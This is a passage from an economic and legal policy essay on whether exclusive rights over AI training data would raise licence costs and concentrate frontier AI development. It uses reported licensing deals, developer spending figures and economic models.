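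The most important difference may be that a learnright would cover the use of facts in training. Neither copyright nor the database right stops a rival newspaper from reporting the same loans. A learnright would let the Times charge a developer for training on the series even if the model retained only the facts. The developer could still train on other reports of the same events, but their owners would have the same right. If only one newspaper had reported a fact, the right would work much like ownership of that fact for training purposes.

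That cost may be worth accepting because investigative reporting produces mainly facts, which copyright protects badly. A learnright would pay for such reporting more directly than relying on any argument about market dilution, but it would also reward works that already exist, as a longer copyright term would.

Lawmakers would also have to define training. A spam filter learns from emails, a search engine learns from the pages it ranks, and a linguist may fit a statistical model to a century of novels. Few people want any of them to need millions of licences. Ross's search engine learned from headnotes but generated no text, so a right limited to generative models would not have covered it, even though the Third Circuit found its competition unfair enough to rule against it. Extending the right to all machine learning would cover Ross but also the linguist, unless lawmakers added exceptions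 for research.

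## What would data licences cost a large developer and a new one?

If a country adopted a learnright, or if American courts extended *Ross* to chatbots, developers would need licences for much of what they now copy without asking. Nobody knows what those licences would cost. The best guide is what developers have paid in existing deals, but it is rough, because most of those deals cover more than training and the parties signed them without knowing whether the law required a licence.

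### Known prices

Most of the prices below come from company filings and press reports that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected for 2020 to 2025. The terms of News Corp's newer deal with Meta come from Davies (2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | News archive and current articles | More than $250 million over five years |
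| News Corp | Meta | News articles | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc. | OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| Wiley | Several, including Anthropic | Scientific publications | $23 million |
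| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Freepik | Unnamed AI firms | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents an image |
| Independent video makers | OpenAI and Meta | Unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute |

Meta's deal with News Corp seems to be the largest news deal of 2026 with a published price, and it pays about as much as OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp in 2024. Other sellers have disclosed less. Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker and Vogue, signed with Meta for an undisclosed sum. People Inc. earned $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. That November, Anthropic signed its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

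The market for data licences is not growing for everybody. Reddit's shares fell 21 percent in August 2026 after it announced no new data deals (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). Its sales that quarter were $805 million, so the Google licence brings in about 2 percent of its revenue.

These prices may overstate what permission to train would cost. *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) points out that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts, so Google must be paying for reliable access to them. Sag reads OpenAI's deals with news publishers as buying access to paywalled articles and the right to summarise them in ChatGPT's answers. Later evidence supports him. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) finds that deals commonly let chatbots consult a publisher's articles when answering users. Rob Kelly, who has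 logged 99 deals, thinks training is becoming less common in them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

Matthew Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, suspects that developers call their licences "access agreements" because a visible market in training licences would weaken their fair use defence (*Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, 2025). He also thinks they have avoided some deals for the same reason. Sellers now bargain with developers who may be free to train on their works without a licence. A clear exclusive right would strengthen the sellers' position, so prices could rise even if the licence covered less.

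### Who buys, and who gets the money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas charted 78 deals and describe the market as relatively concentrated, but they print the terms of only 24. The only licence they mark as exclusive in that list is News Corp's with OpenAI. (Two other entries marked exclusive are purchases of a company or of a large stake in one.) That exclusivity must have limits, since News Corp has now sold its articles to Meta as well.

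*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals. The parties to 57 of them gave no price, and the other 16 total $677.3 million. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity in 3, while 8 buyers were undisclosed. Only 6 of the 73 deals share revenue with the people who made the material. In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's list, 7 of 24 deals pay them in some form.

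The two collections surely overlap, so they don't confirm each other as independent samples would. Both also rely on what companies chose or had to disclose. Listed companies announce large deals to impress investors, while a small developer that buys a few datasets has no reason to announce them, so OpenAI's real share of purchases is probably less than a third.

Developers spend heavily on having new data written. Mercor, a company that hires physicians, lawyers and other experts to write training examples for AI labs, had revenue of about $450 million a year in 2025. That is about two-thirds of the total licence payments that Jia and colleagues could add up. Mercor passes part of it to the experts as hourly pay. An entrant that wants expert-written data has to pay for them under any legal regime, but it can fit the number of hours it buys to its budget.

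### What it costs to build a model

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, and the final run is the smaller part of the total cost. The research group Epoch AI found that final runs used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Yearly spending is better documented. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, and had revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch based these figures on press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $142 million on research computing, and had revenue of $53 million. Z.ai spent $312 million in half a year, including $183 million on research computing, and had revenue of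 $27 million. If final runs made up less than half of research computing spending, MiniMax's final runs cost under $71 million in total over those nine months.

The largest developers' spending has since grown far beyond these sums. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, according to Epoch AI. Revenue has grown too. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter, and SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports that OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month in the spring.

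The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in the 2025 *Bartz* settlement was about a third of its revenue that year, but by the third quarter of 2026 the company was taking in that much every eight days. The settlement is less than 2 percent of the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). It is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. MiniMax's total spending, at its 2025 rate, would take more than three and a half years to reach $1.5 billion.

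### When a fee keeps a developer out

A developer will build a model if it expects to earn more than it spends:

E[*R*] > *C* + *S* + *L*

Here E[*R*] is expected revenue, allowing for the chance that the model fails, *C* is the cost of computing, *S* is the cost of staff and *L* is the cost of licences. Each term covers the whole period for which the developer is planning, since neither Anthropic nor MiniMax covered its costs in 2025. The licence term can take several forms:

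*L* = *F* + *kN* + *s* × E[*R*]

*F* is a flat fee, *k* is a price per work, *N* is the number of works, and *s* is a share of revenue. Entry depends on how large *L* is compared with the developer's surplus, E[*R*] − *C* − *S*. A developer that expects a large profit can go ahead even if the fee is a large part of its budget, but a small fee can stop a project that would barely have broken even.

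The table compares three possible licence bills with Anthropic's 2025 figures, MiniMax's figures scaled up to a full year, and those of an invented start-up that spends $10 million and earns $1 million. The first bill is the combined yearly cost of News Corp's and Dotdash Meredith's deals with OpenAI and Reddit's deal with Google, about $126 million. The second is a one-time payment of $3,000 per book, close to the *Bartz* figure, for 500,000 books, or $1.5 billion in total. The third is 1 percent of revenue.

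| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, 2025 | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $9.7 billion | $419 million | $10 million |
| Yearly revenue | $4.5 billion | $71 million | $1 million |
| Three deals, as a share of spending | 1.3% | 30% | 1,260% |
| Books, as a share of one year's spending | 15% | 358% | 15,000% |
| 1% of revenue, as a share of spending | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Suppose each developer expects its revenue over its planning period to exceed its computing and staff costs by 25 percent. That figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the true one. A company of Anthropic's 2025 size would then expect a yearly surplus of about $2.4 billion. It could pay for the three deals with a small part of that, and one year's surplus would also cover all the books.

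MiniMax would expect a surplus of about $105 million, which is less than the three deals cost, so it would stay out. The books would cost as much as fourteen years of that surplus. With a 25 percent surplus, the three deals exclude every developer that spends less than about $504 million a year, and no others.

The 1 percent share would take one-twentieth of the surplus from all three developers, so it would stop only one that was already close to breaking even. It also costs little if the model fails, whereas a flat fee is due either way. This matters more to an entrant, which is more likely to fail than a company with a popular product. But in this example a 20 percent share would use up every developer's whole surplus.

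A start-up with $10 million could not train a frontier model even without data fees, because the computing alone costs far more. The fees matter most for companies like MiniMax, which can raise hundreds of millions of dollars and are trying to catch up.

Payments under a revenue share grow with revenue, which suits entrants but may come to displease large developers. In 2025 the share would have cost Anthropic $45 million, much less than the three deals. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would cost about $680 million a year, more than five times as much as the deals. Flat fees cost a developer less than the share once its yearly revenue passes $12.6 billion. People Inc.'s agreement with Meta has a flat fee. The publisher's chief innovation officer calls it "all-you-can-eat", so the cost per user falls as Meta's audience grows.

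A licence that charges a share of revenue also has to define revenue. Epoch AI finds that the leading Chinese AI firms earn money partly through cloud services and advertising. A company that uses its model to sell more advertising can dispute how much of that income comes from the model.

### Would sellers charge a newcomer less?

The flat-fee results are too pessimistic because they assume that an entrant pays as much as OpenAI and Google. Many companies can use the same data, so News Corp loses nothing by also licensing its archive to a company that can afford only $2 million, unless that company takes away its readers. A seller that insisted on $50 million from everyone would earn nothing from small buyers.

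Some sellers have begun to charge by use. Tobitt reports that Reach, which publishes the British newspapers the Mirror and the Express, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon in 2026. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a collective licence that divides payments by how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Usage-based prices could suit a new developer, because it would start with few users. Stratton also lists start-ups such as Created by Humans and Human Native AI that arrange licences, particularly for smaller developers.

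Several things limit how far prices will fall. A seller's lawyers cost about the same for a $200,000 licence as for a $50 million one, so publishers may ignore small buyers unless a broker or a collecting society sells on standard terms. A large buyer may also demand a promise that nobody else gets a better price. And a large developer can pay partly with its own product, while an entrant whose model nobody wants yet has to pay in cash. News Corp took some of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

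Charging by use also works much better for answers than for training, because a company can log each article its chatbot looks up but can't measure what each article added to the model.

### Licensing the whole web, or only professional work

Sag thinks licensing training data at the scale of the web will never be realistic. Stratton thinks licensing is feasible and that developers have admitted as much, but argues only about professional work and sets aside forum posts, reviews and most other amateur writing. The two may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

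Sag gives two main reasons. First, a single work adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so finding its owner and agreeing a price costs more than the work is worth. A developer can bargain with Condé Nast, which controls many magazines, but not with tens of thousands of separate authors. Second, the large owners do not have enough text. He and Peter Yu calculate that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, an older Meta model.

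That figure implies about 47 million tokens a year, or roughly 520 for each of the 250 articles that the Times says it publishes daily. This looks low for a newspaper article, but even at double that length, the Times would need 158,000 years to produce as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. The comparison with a single newspaper is a little unfair, because a thousand publishers as productive as the Times, each with a century of archives, would hold nearly 5 trillion tokens, about a third of Llama 3's training text. The stronger objection is that there are not a thousand such publishers, and that their articles would lack the variety of the web, as Sag also says.

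Stratton replies that the number of professional sellers is manageable. His former employer has about 110 member publishers, and a licence from one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. Fifteen news groups account for 10 to 13 percent of the web addresses in three early collections of training text. These figures support his narrow claim, but they also support Sag's, since roughly nine-tenths of those addresses belong to others.

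Known prices allow a rough test of whether developers could afford the licences. If each of the fifteen news groups charged what News Corp charges, and each of the 110 publishers charged one developer the $23 million that Wiley apparently earned from several buyers combined, the total would be about $3.3 billion a year. This is probably much too high, because most of these sellers are smaller than News Corp and Wiley. Even so, it is only 8 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on computing at its third-quarter rate. A year earlier it would have been a third of everything the company spent, and it is nearly eight times MiniMax's yearly budget.

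So Stratton is right about the few largest developers, but his case is much weaker for the rest. As evidence that developers can afford licences, he cites a comment by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that a multi-billion-dollar company might manage it. In the same sentence, the firm warns that smaller start-ups "will be shut out of the development race entirely". Anthropic likewise told the US Copyright Office that only "the most highly resourced entities" could handle the cost. Stratton finds the concern for start-ups unconvincing, and these companies did have an interest in making licensing sound harmful. Even so, the MiniMax figures suggest the concern is justified wherever sellers charge flat fees at today's prices.

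Sag's word "never" may be too strong for some kinds of data. A billion images would cost $20–40 million at Freepik's prices, and OpenAI must have used at least that many for GPT-6 Astra. A million hours of video would cost $60–240 million at the rates paid to independent video makers. Stock collections are less varied than the web, but a large developer could afford that much data.

Text from the open web is harder to license. At the *Bartz* price, and assuming that a book holds about 130,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens would cost some $230 billion, more than the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. Nobody would pay that rate for forum posts, and most of their authors would accept far less. The larger obstacle is reaching the authors. If software cut the cost of finding each author and processing the payment to $10, reaching fifty million of them would cost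 $500 million, not counting the payments themselves. That is 1 percent of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026, and more than MiniMax spends in a year. More money would not help with authors who are anonymous or dead, or who never answer.

Collective licensing would avoid the search, but the money would still have to be divided. Sag compares it with ASCAP, an American society that licenses songs and knows what radio stations play. ASCAP pays people by direct deposit once they have earned at least $1, or by cheque once they have earned $100. At ten cents an article, the equal split in the Indian example, a writer would need ten articles in the training data to get a deposit and a thousand to get a cheque. Sag expects such a body to pay almost nobody except the large owners who already have deals, and to work more like a tax. The Yahoo licence is not evidence against this, because it pays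 for articles that a chatbot looks up, and Sag already accepts that there is a case for licensing those.

A rule that required permission for every text would leave even the richest developer with only openly licensed material and whatever professional owners agreed to sell. The 500,000 books in the worked example would add about 65 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the text that OpenAI reports using. They may be more useful for training per token than most of the web, but they could not replace it. A right limited to professional work, with amateur text left free or covered by an opt-out, would avoid most of this shortage, and who could afford to train would then depend on the fees.

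## Would data rights concentrate frontier development in fewer firms or countries?

At today's prices, licence fees could keep out a developer of MiniMax's size while barely affecting Anthropic. A data right also lets owners refuse a licence, sell to a single buyer or sue, and any of these could further reduce the number of frontier developers. The law professor Daryl Lim says in PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide* that only a handful of firms can train frontier models, and that they often also control computing, data, cloud services and distribution. A data right matters here only if it adds to the concentration that computing and staff costs already cause.

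### Fixed costs and lawsuits

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, describes in ProMarket how licensing could reduce the number of AI developers. A developer needs a specialised team to negotiate, audit and integrate a large content deal, and a small company has less revenue to pay for one. Some small developers give up, and others train on data they can get without a licence, which is older and more repetitive, so their models are worse. With fewer developers, users pay more for AI, and publishers earn less because fewer buyers bid for their work. Peukert expects concentration among publishers too, since only the largest can bargain with AI companies directly.

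The weakest assumption in this argument is that a model would perform much worse without licensed material. Peukert's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites evidence that language models answer questions about copyrighted books better when their training data included those books. That evidence does not show how much worse a model would be at other tasks without them. Nagaraj, who carried out the Landsat study, raises the same question in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume of essays from the US Copyright Office. He asks what would happen if newspapers charged for training and online forums did not. If developers could switch to forum posts with little loss in performance, newspapers would have to keep their prices low, and the fees would exclude hardly any developers.

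Legal risk also falls hardest on small firms, because a defence costs about the same whatever the defendant's revenue. García, a copyright scholar writing in the same magazine, says the lawsuit over Google Books lasted about a decade and argues that such a case would put a start-up out of business. Ross closed the year after Thomson Reuters sued it. Statutory damages add to the risk because American courts base them on the number of works infringed rather than the defendant's revenue. A developer that took 10,000 registered books from a pirate library could owe between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion, even if it had no customers.

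Owners who want money have a reason to sue rich companies first, which protects small developers a little. It does not protect a developer sued by a competitor, as Ross was, because the competitor gains if the developer closes.

A clear new right could reduce this risk, much of which comes from uncertainty about the law. American copyright owners had filed 50 lawsuits against AI companies by September 2025, according to Peukert, and fewer cases would be worth fighting if the law clearly allowed free use or clearly required a licence. Under a licence requirement, though, a small developer would spend more on licences even as its legal fees fell.

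### Exclusive deals

García argues that large developers are building "data moats" by signing exclusive contracts for major archives. Entrants cannot buy those archives, so their models are weaker, while the leaders earn more and buy more archives. Her examples are OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp.

All three of those sellers have also signed deals with one of OpenAI's rivals: Reddit and the Associated Press with Google, and News Corp with Meta. This lets them sell the same content twice. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and up to $50 million from Meta, so a company that wanted exclusive rights to its archive would have to offer around $100 million. Shutting out rivals probably isn't worth the extra $50 million when they can train on many other newspapers.

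Peukert argues that early access or volume discounts can work much like exclusive deals. This is hard to check because most contracts are secret. Exclusive deals are more plausible for material without substitutes, such as the main archive in a small language.

García's remedy is a compulsory access licence. An owner could sell exclusively for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which anyone could use the material at a statutory rate. She would make that rate somewhat less attractive to owners than a good private deal, so that they would prefer to license several developers voluntarily. The remedy would do little harm if exclusive deals stay rare. But it applies only after an exclusive deal, so it would not affect an owner that refuses to license to anyone.

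### Refusal by a competitor

Thomson Reuters refused a licence to Ross, which wanted to compete with it. A newspaper has less reason to refuse a general-purpose developer, although it may fear losing readers to a chatbot. AI developers that own platforms have the strongest motives to refuse. Google, for instance, bars other companies from training on YouTube videos. García notes that xAI, which makes the Grok models, acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Developers also limit each other's use of their models' outputs for distillation.

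Google does not need a new right to keep rivals from training on YouTube videos, because it can rely on its terms of use and on technical barriers. A new right would add a claim against a developer that got the videos from somebody else. Its effect would depend on who held it. A database right would probably go to the platform. Under a learnright, a rival could buy permission from the people who made the videos without asking Google. Google would still have an advantage, because people accept its terms when they upload, while a rival would have to find them one by one.

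Of the worries about data rights, the EU record best supports the one that owners will refuse access. The football leagues, the British Horseracing Board, Ryanair and some French local authorities all tried to control data that nobody else could supply. The Commission found its clearest examples of blocked access among public authorities like the French ones.

The database right's record is a poor test of the other worries. A database user typically needed one licence or a few, whereas a frontier developer might need thousands, so the reviews could not detect the combined effect of that many fixed costs. No small group of rich companies was bidding for the same databases, as AI developers now bid for archives. And the risk of a lawsuit did not deter users who had hardly heard of the right.

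### Firms that already have the data

Nagaraj names Google's Gmail archive and Adobe's stock photographs as collections that start-ups cannot match. Stronger rights would make such collections more valuable, because every alternative would cost more. Meta, for example, has trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that anyone can scrape those posts, but this helps other developers only while training on them is free. If users had an exclusive right over training, Meta could get their permission through its terms of service, while other developers would have to ask users separately.

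Owning more data may not decide which firm leads. Abbott and Marar point out that in September 2023 OpenAI had a commanding lead over Google and Meta, though both had far more user data. But OpenAI had trained largely on free web pages. Its success shows that good engineering can outweigh a rival's private data when most other data is free. If OpenAI had needed a licence for every text in its early years, it would have found it much harder to catch Google.

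Developers that trained before a right took effect would have another advantage. Anthropic's settlement did not require it to withdraw any model. An entrant that began training after Congress passed a learnright would have to pay for the kind of material that OpenAI and Anthropic used without paying.

That head start would shrink, because a developer copies and processes its text again whenever it trains a new model from scratch, and the right would cover the new model too. Data also lose value with age. In a field experiment on news recommendations, Peukert and colleagues found that personalisation stopped raising click rates after a day and a half without fresh data on readers' clicks. A language model's knowledge ages much more slowly, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its speed.

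Developers would have a longer-lasting advantage from using old models to train new ones. OpenAI lists text from GPT-5.6 among the training data for GPT-6 Astra. A model trained on novels without permission can write training examples for its successor, and no novelist could trace their own contribution. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by charging developers a share of the revenue from every model on sale, regardless of when it was trained.

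### The argument that rights open the market

Carrier and Slater, writing in Lawfare, warn against using copyright to weaken large technology companies, because the limits on copyright also protect competition. Copyhype (2025), a blog that defends copyright, replies that they have this backwards, citing Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Barnett reasons that without property rights, data have no price, so a company that only produces data struggles to raise money. The work then moves into firms that can fund it from other income. Producing data, he writes, "can only be supported when embedded within integrated structures". Those structures take more capital to build, so weak rights would raise the cost of entry.

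Copyhype uses Anthropic's book-scanning project as an example. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google Books, spent tens of millions of dollars, and kept even the dataset's existence secret. When developers can train on books without a license, every large developer has a reason to build a private library like this, which new firms cannot buy. With clear rights, a specialist could license the books once and sell the dataset to every developer.

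Copyhype is right that unlicensed data are not free, but Barnett's reasoning applies to only part of the data business. Mercor earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from expert-written examples without building frontier models, because it can deliver the examples privately under contract. The reasoning applies better to published work, which anyone can copy. Even there, it implies more independent data producers, not necessarily more model developers. A strong right could keep independent newspapers in business while pricing out developers like MiniMax.

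Barnett also doubts that AI is as prone to monopoly as regulators fear. He recalls how quickly Nokia and BlackBerry lost their markets, and finds that AI developers typically have non-exclusive partnerships with several large platforms, which make capital cheaper. A developer with a rich partner could pay for data licences more easily, but it would depend on a company that may be building a competing model.

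### Open data and the cost of computing

Abbott and Marar go further and deny that data are currently a barrier to entry. They report that by November 2024, seventeen laboratories had built models better than GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its rivals a year earlier. Entrants could scrape the web, use open datasets, buy from data brokers or generate synthetic text, and data owners had good reason to sell to small firms as well as large ones. By March 2024, investors had put $435 million into Cohere and $553 million into Mistral.

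Most of these laboratories entered while developers were training on web pages without paying. Their success is good evidence that cheap data allow entry, but not that entry would continue once owners could charge. Abbott and Marar themselves warn that giving people property rights in their platform data would raise costs for new competitors. Investors' willingness to pay does not guarantee entry either, since they have no reason to fund a licence that costs more than the model will earn.

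They are more convincing when they say that high entry costs are normal. They would call a cost a barrier that justifies antitrust action only if it leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. By that definition, a licence fee that keeps out MiniMax might not be a barrier if it also paid for journalism that people value more than one extra chatbot.

For most would-be entrants, computing is a tighter limit than data. Peukert cites estimates for several leading models that put hardware at 47 to 65 percent of the development cost, staff at 29 to 49 percent and energy at 2 to 6 percent, with no separate figure for data. The cost of the largest models has more than doubled every year since 2016.

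However, companies pay for computing and data licences from the same budget. A company that can only just afford the computing has nothing left for data, so a licence fee excludes the firms closest to joining the leaders. This effect should weaken if computing costs keep rising faster than licence prices. The number of frontier developers will then depend even more on who can finance data centres, and little on copyright law.

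### The same terms for everyone

A statutory licence would address several of these problems. Under Peukert's proposal in ProMarket, a public authority or collecting society would sell every developer the same blanket licence at a regulated fee, and larger developers would pay more in total. Owners could not refuse to license their data or sell exclusive rights to it, and each developer would deal with one body instead of thousands of owners.

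In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to form organisations that bargain with AI companies over payment and over how the companies use the data. They argue that because information is so cheap to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it.

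Offering every developer the same terms keeps the market open only if the price rises with revenue or use. If a public body sets the rate, large developers would have a reason to argue for a flat fee, and they could send more lawyers to the hearing than smaller ones.

Collective bargaining adds another risk, because an organisation that represents most of a field can charge a monopoly price. Vincent and colleagues want producers to have market power, and they ask governments to confirm that such organisations do not break antitrust law. Their plan might well move money and influence from AI companies to writers and scientists, but it could also leave fewer AI companies.

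### What the economic models assume

Economists have modelled several of these rules, but they mostly fix the number of AI companies in advance. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes many creators and a single AI company, and rules out negotiation because there are too many works to license. Creators choose how much to invest in quality, and the company chooses how good to make its AI. With some probability, a user can get a given work through the AI without buying it. Creators invest the most under full copyright, when the company trains on nothing, and less without copyright, when it trains on everything.

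In a 2024 version of the paper, Gans shows that free training is better for society than full copyright if

γ > E[ρ]² / (2(1 − E[ρ]))

Here γ measures how much good content reduces the cost of training, and E[ρ] is the average of ρ. At γ = 1, content of quality 1 would halve that cost. If users can get a fifth of works through the AI, γ has to exceed only 0.025, but if they can get four-fifths, it has to exceed 1.6. So the case for free training is strong while AI seldom replaces the works it learned from, and weakens quickly as it replaces more of them.

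Gans finds that a third rule can do better than either: the company trains on everything, then compensates any creator whose losses pass a threshold. Creators have more reason to invest than they would without copyright, and the company still has all the data. The result requires the company to be profitable after paying damages. That is a minor condition in the model, which has only one company, but in a real market it would decide which entrants survive. Damages based on lost sales should be easier on entrants than a flat fee, because a chatbot with few users replaces few sales, but the cost of defending against claims would not shrink in the same way.

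*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) also assumes one AI company, and examines how well strong individual rights would pay creators. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort. Suppose that effort *h* costs a creator *ch*²/2 and adds *h* to the value of the AI, as it does in the model for a completely original creator. Society's gain is *h* − *ch*²/2, which is greatest at *h* = 1/*c*. To get effort *h*, the company has to pay *ch* per unit, or *ch*² in total. Its profit is therefore *h* − *ch*², which is greatest at *h* = 1/(2*c*). The company offers a lower price than would be best for society, and the original creator does half as much work as would be best.

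Creators whose work resembles everyone else's lose less than those whose work is more original, a difference the paper calls an "originality penalty". In a market with very many similar creators, each does about 79 percent of the ideal amount of work. An organisation that bargained for all the creators could correct the penalty if it knew their costs and contributions, but a real collecting society would not know them.

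Because the model assumes a single buyer, it cannot show whether data rights reduce the number of buyers. It does suggest that if they did, creators would earn less from rights meant to pay them, because fewer companies would compete for their work.

The European Parliament's study compares more rules. Peukert assumes that an AI system is worth more when it can train on a larger share of existing works and when creators keep adding new ones. With illustrative numbers, society gains $98.8 billion a year under a statutory licence, $84.6 billion under a licensing market in which both sides have equal bargaining power, $79.8 billion under free use and $73.9 billion under an opt-out. Free use does badly because creators aren't paid for new work, and an opt-out does worse because it also removes some existing works from training. Peukert stresses that the figures are not policy advice.

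The assumption about new work has some support. In several studies of stock-photo platforms, contributions fell by about a fifth after the platforms let AI companies train on the photographs or let users upload AI images. Stock photographers may react more strongly than other creators, since image generators compete with them directly.

The study takes competition among AI companies as an input. The price of AI in the model is *A*(1 − κ)/(1 − κ*r*), where *A* is the most that any user would pay, *r* is the royalty as a share of revenue, and κ is higher in a more competitive market. With κ at 0.9, a 10 percent royalty raises the price from 10 to 11 percent of *A*. With κ at 0.5, the price without a royalty is what a monopolist would charge, and the same royalty raises it from 50 to 52.6 percent of *A*. The loss from users who stop buying because of the royalty is about thirteen times as large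 in the second case. Peukert accordingly recommends strong competition policy alongside the licence, and notes that the best royalty can fall close to zero when competition is weak. The ranking therefore depends partly on how competitive the market is, which data rights might themselves change. If they reduced competition, they would weaken the case for charging the royalty.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models one platform and two creators, such as a stock-photo site with its own image generator and two photographers. If the site does not pay for training data, it has to keep the weaker photographer's sales going, or she will leave and take her pictures with her. If it does pay, her data income is enough to keep her, so the site raises the price of photographs and she loses all her sales to the generator. Both photographers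 earn more than they would without data payments, but consumers are worse off.

### Training where the law is loosest

A country that restricts training within its borders may send it elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over an image model trained on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Getty obtained permission to appeal. Unless a higher court disagrees, a developer may train a model abroad on works it could not lawfully copy in Britain, then sell that model in Britain.

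The Munich ruling on song lyrics gives owners more leverage. If a model contains a copy of the works it has memorised, owners may be able to object in any country where the developer offers the model. But this would apply only to memorised works, which are probably a small part of the model's training data.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates access to the market. Every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, which is not binding by itself, this holds wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards. The Commission enforces the duty, and the Act gives copyright holders no claim for damages. Copying on a server in Texas remains outside EU copyright law.

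Rules of this kind stop developers from escaping by moving, but they can concentrate the market that adopts them by driving out smaller developers. Suppose that only the EU required licences, that these cost $126 million a year, the combined price of the News Corp, Dotdash Meredith and Reddit deals, and that each developer earned a fifth of its surplus in Europe. With the 25 percent surplus assumed for 2025, Anthropic would lose about $480 million a year by leaving, so it would pay. MiniMax would lose about $21 million, so it would withdraw. Europeans would have fewer suppliers, although the world might have as many frontier developers as before. A royalty on European sales would avoid this, because each company would pay in proportion to what it earned there.

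Companies sometimes withhold models. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though the dispute was mainly about privacy. The AI Act's current copyright duty is unlikely to drive many developers away, because respecting opt-outs costs much less than buying licences.

So far, copyright law seems to have mattered less than capital, chips, electricity and skilled staff in deciding where developers train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. Japan has allowed free training since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, but neither has become a centre of frontier development. Peukert reports that research output, patents and new companies grow about 0.5 percent faster in countries with data-mining exceptions or similar rules,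 but warns that it is hard to separate the law's effect from other differences between countries.

This evidence is limited because American developers have behaved as if training were free at home, so they have had no reason to leave. Nobody knows how they would respond to an American learnright. Their existing data centres would keep them in the country for some time, but they could build the next ones in Japan. A smaller developer that rents its computing could move much sooner.

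OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones could not. OpenAI would benefit from being able to train on data for free. Its warning also treats data as the main difference between the two countries, although the gap in computing is very large. China's rules also require developers to respect intellectual property, but the comparison depends on how strictly officials and courts enforce them. The warning is more convincing for a rule that required permission for every text, because American developers would be short of material no matter how much they paid.

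Whether data rights concentrate frontier development in fewer countries depends on which countries create them. An exclusive right that applies only inside Britain or Australia forces local developers to train abroad but doesn't affect American ones, so it probably adds to the American lead. An exclusive right in the United States would constrain the leading developers. It could spread frontier development to more countries but reduce the number of firms doing it.

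## Who may train on what a model's users put in and get out?

Public use of a model produces training data that nobody could have scraped from the web beforehand. Users put in questions, files and corrections, and the model returns answers. The developer can train on both. Rivals mostly want the answers, because training on them can replace some of the computing they cannot afford.

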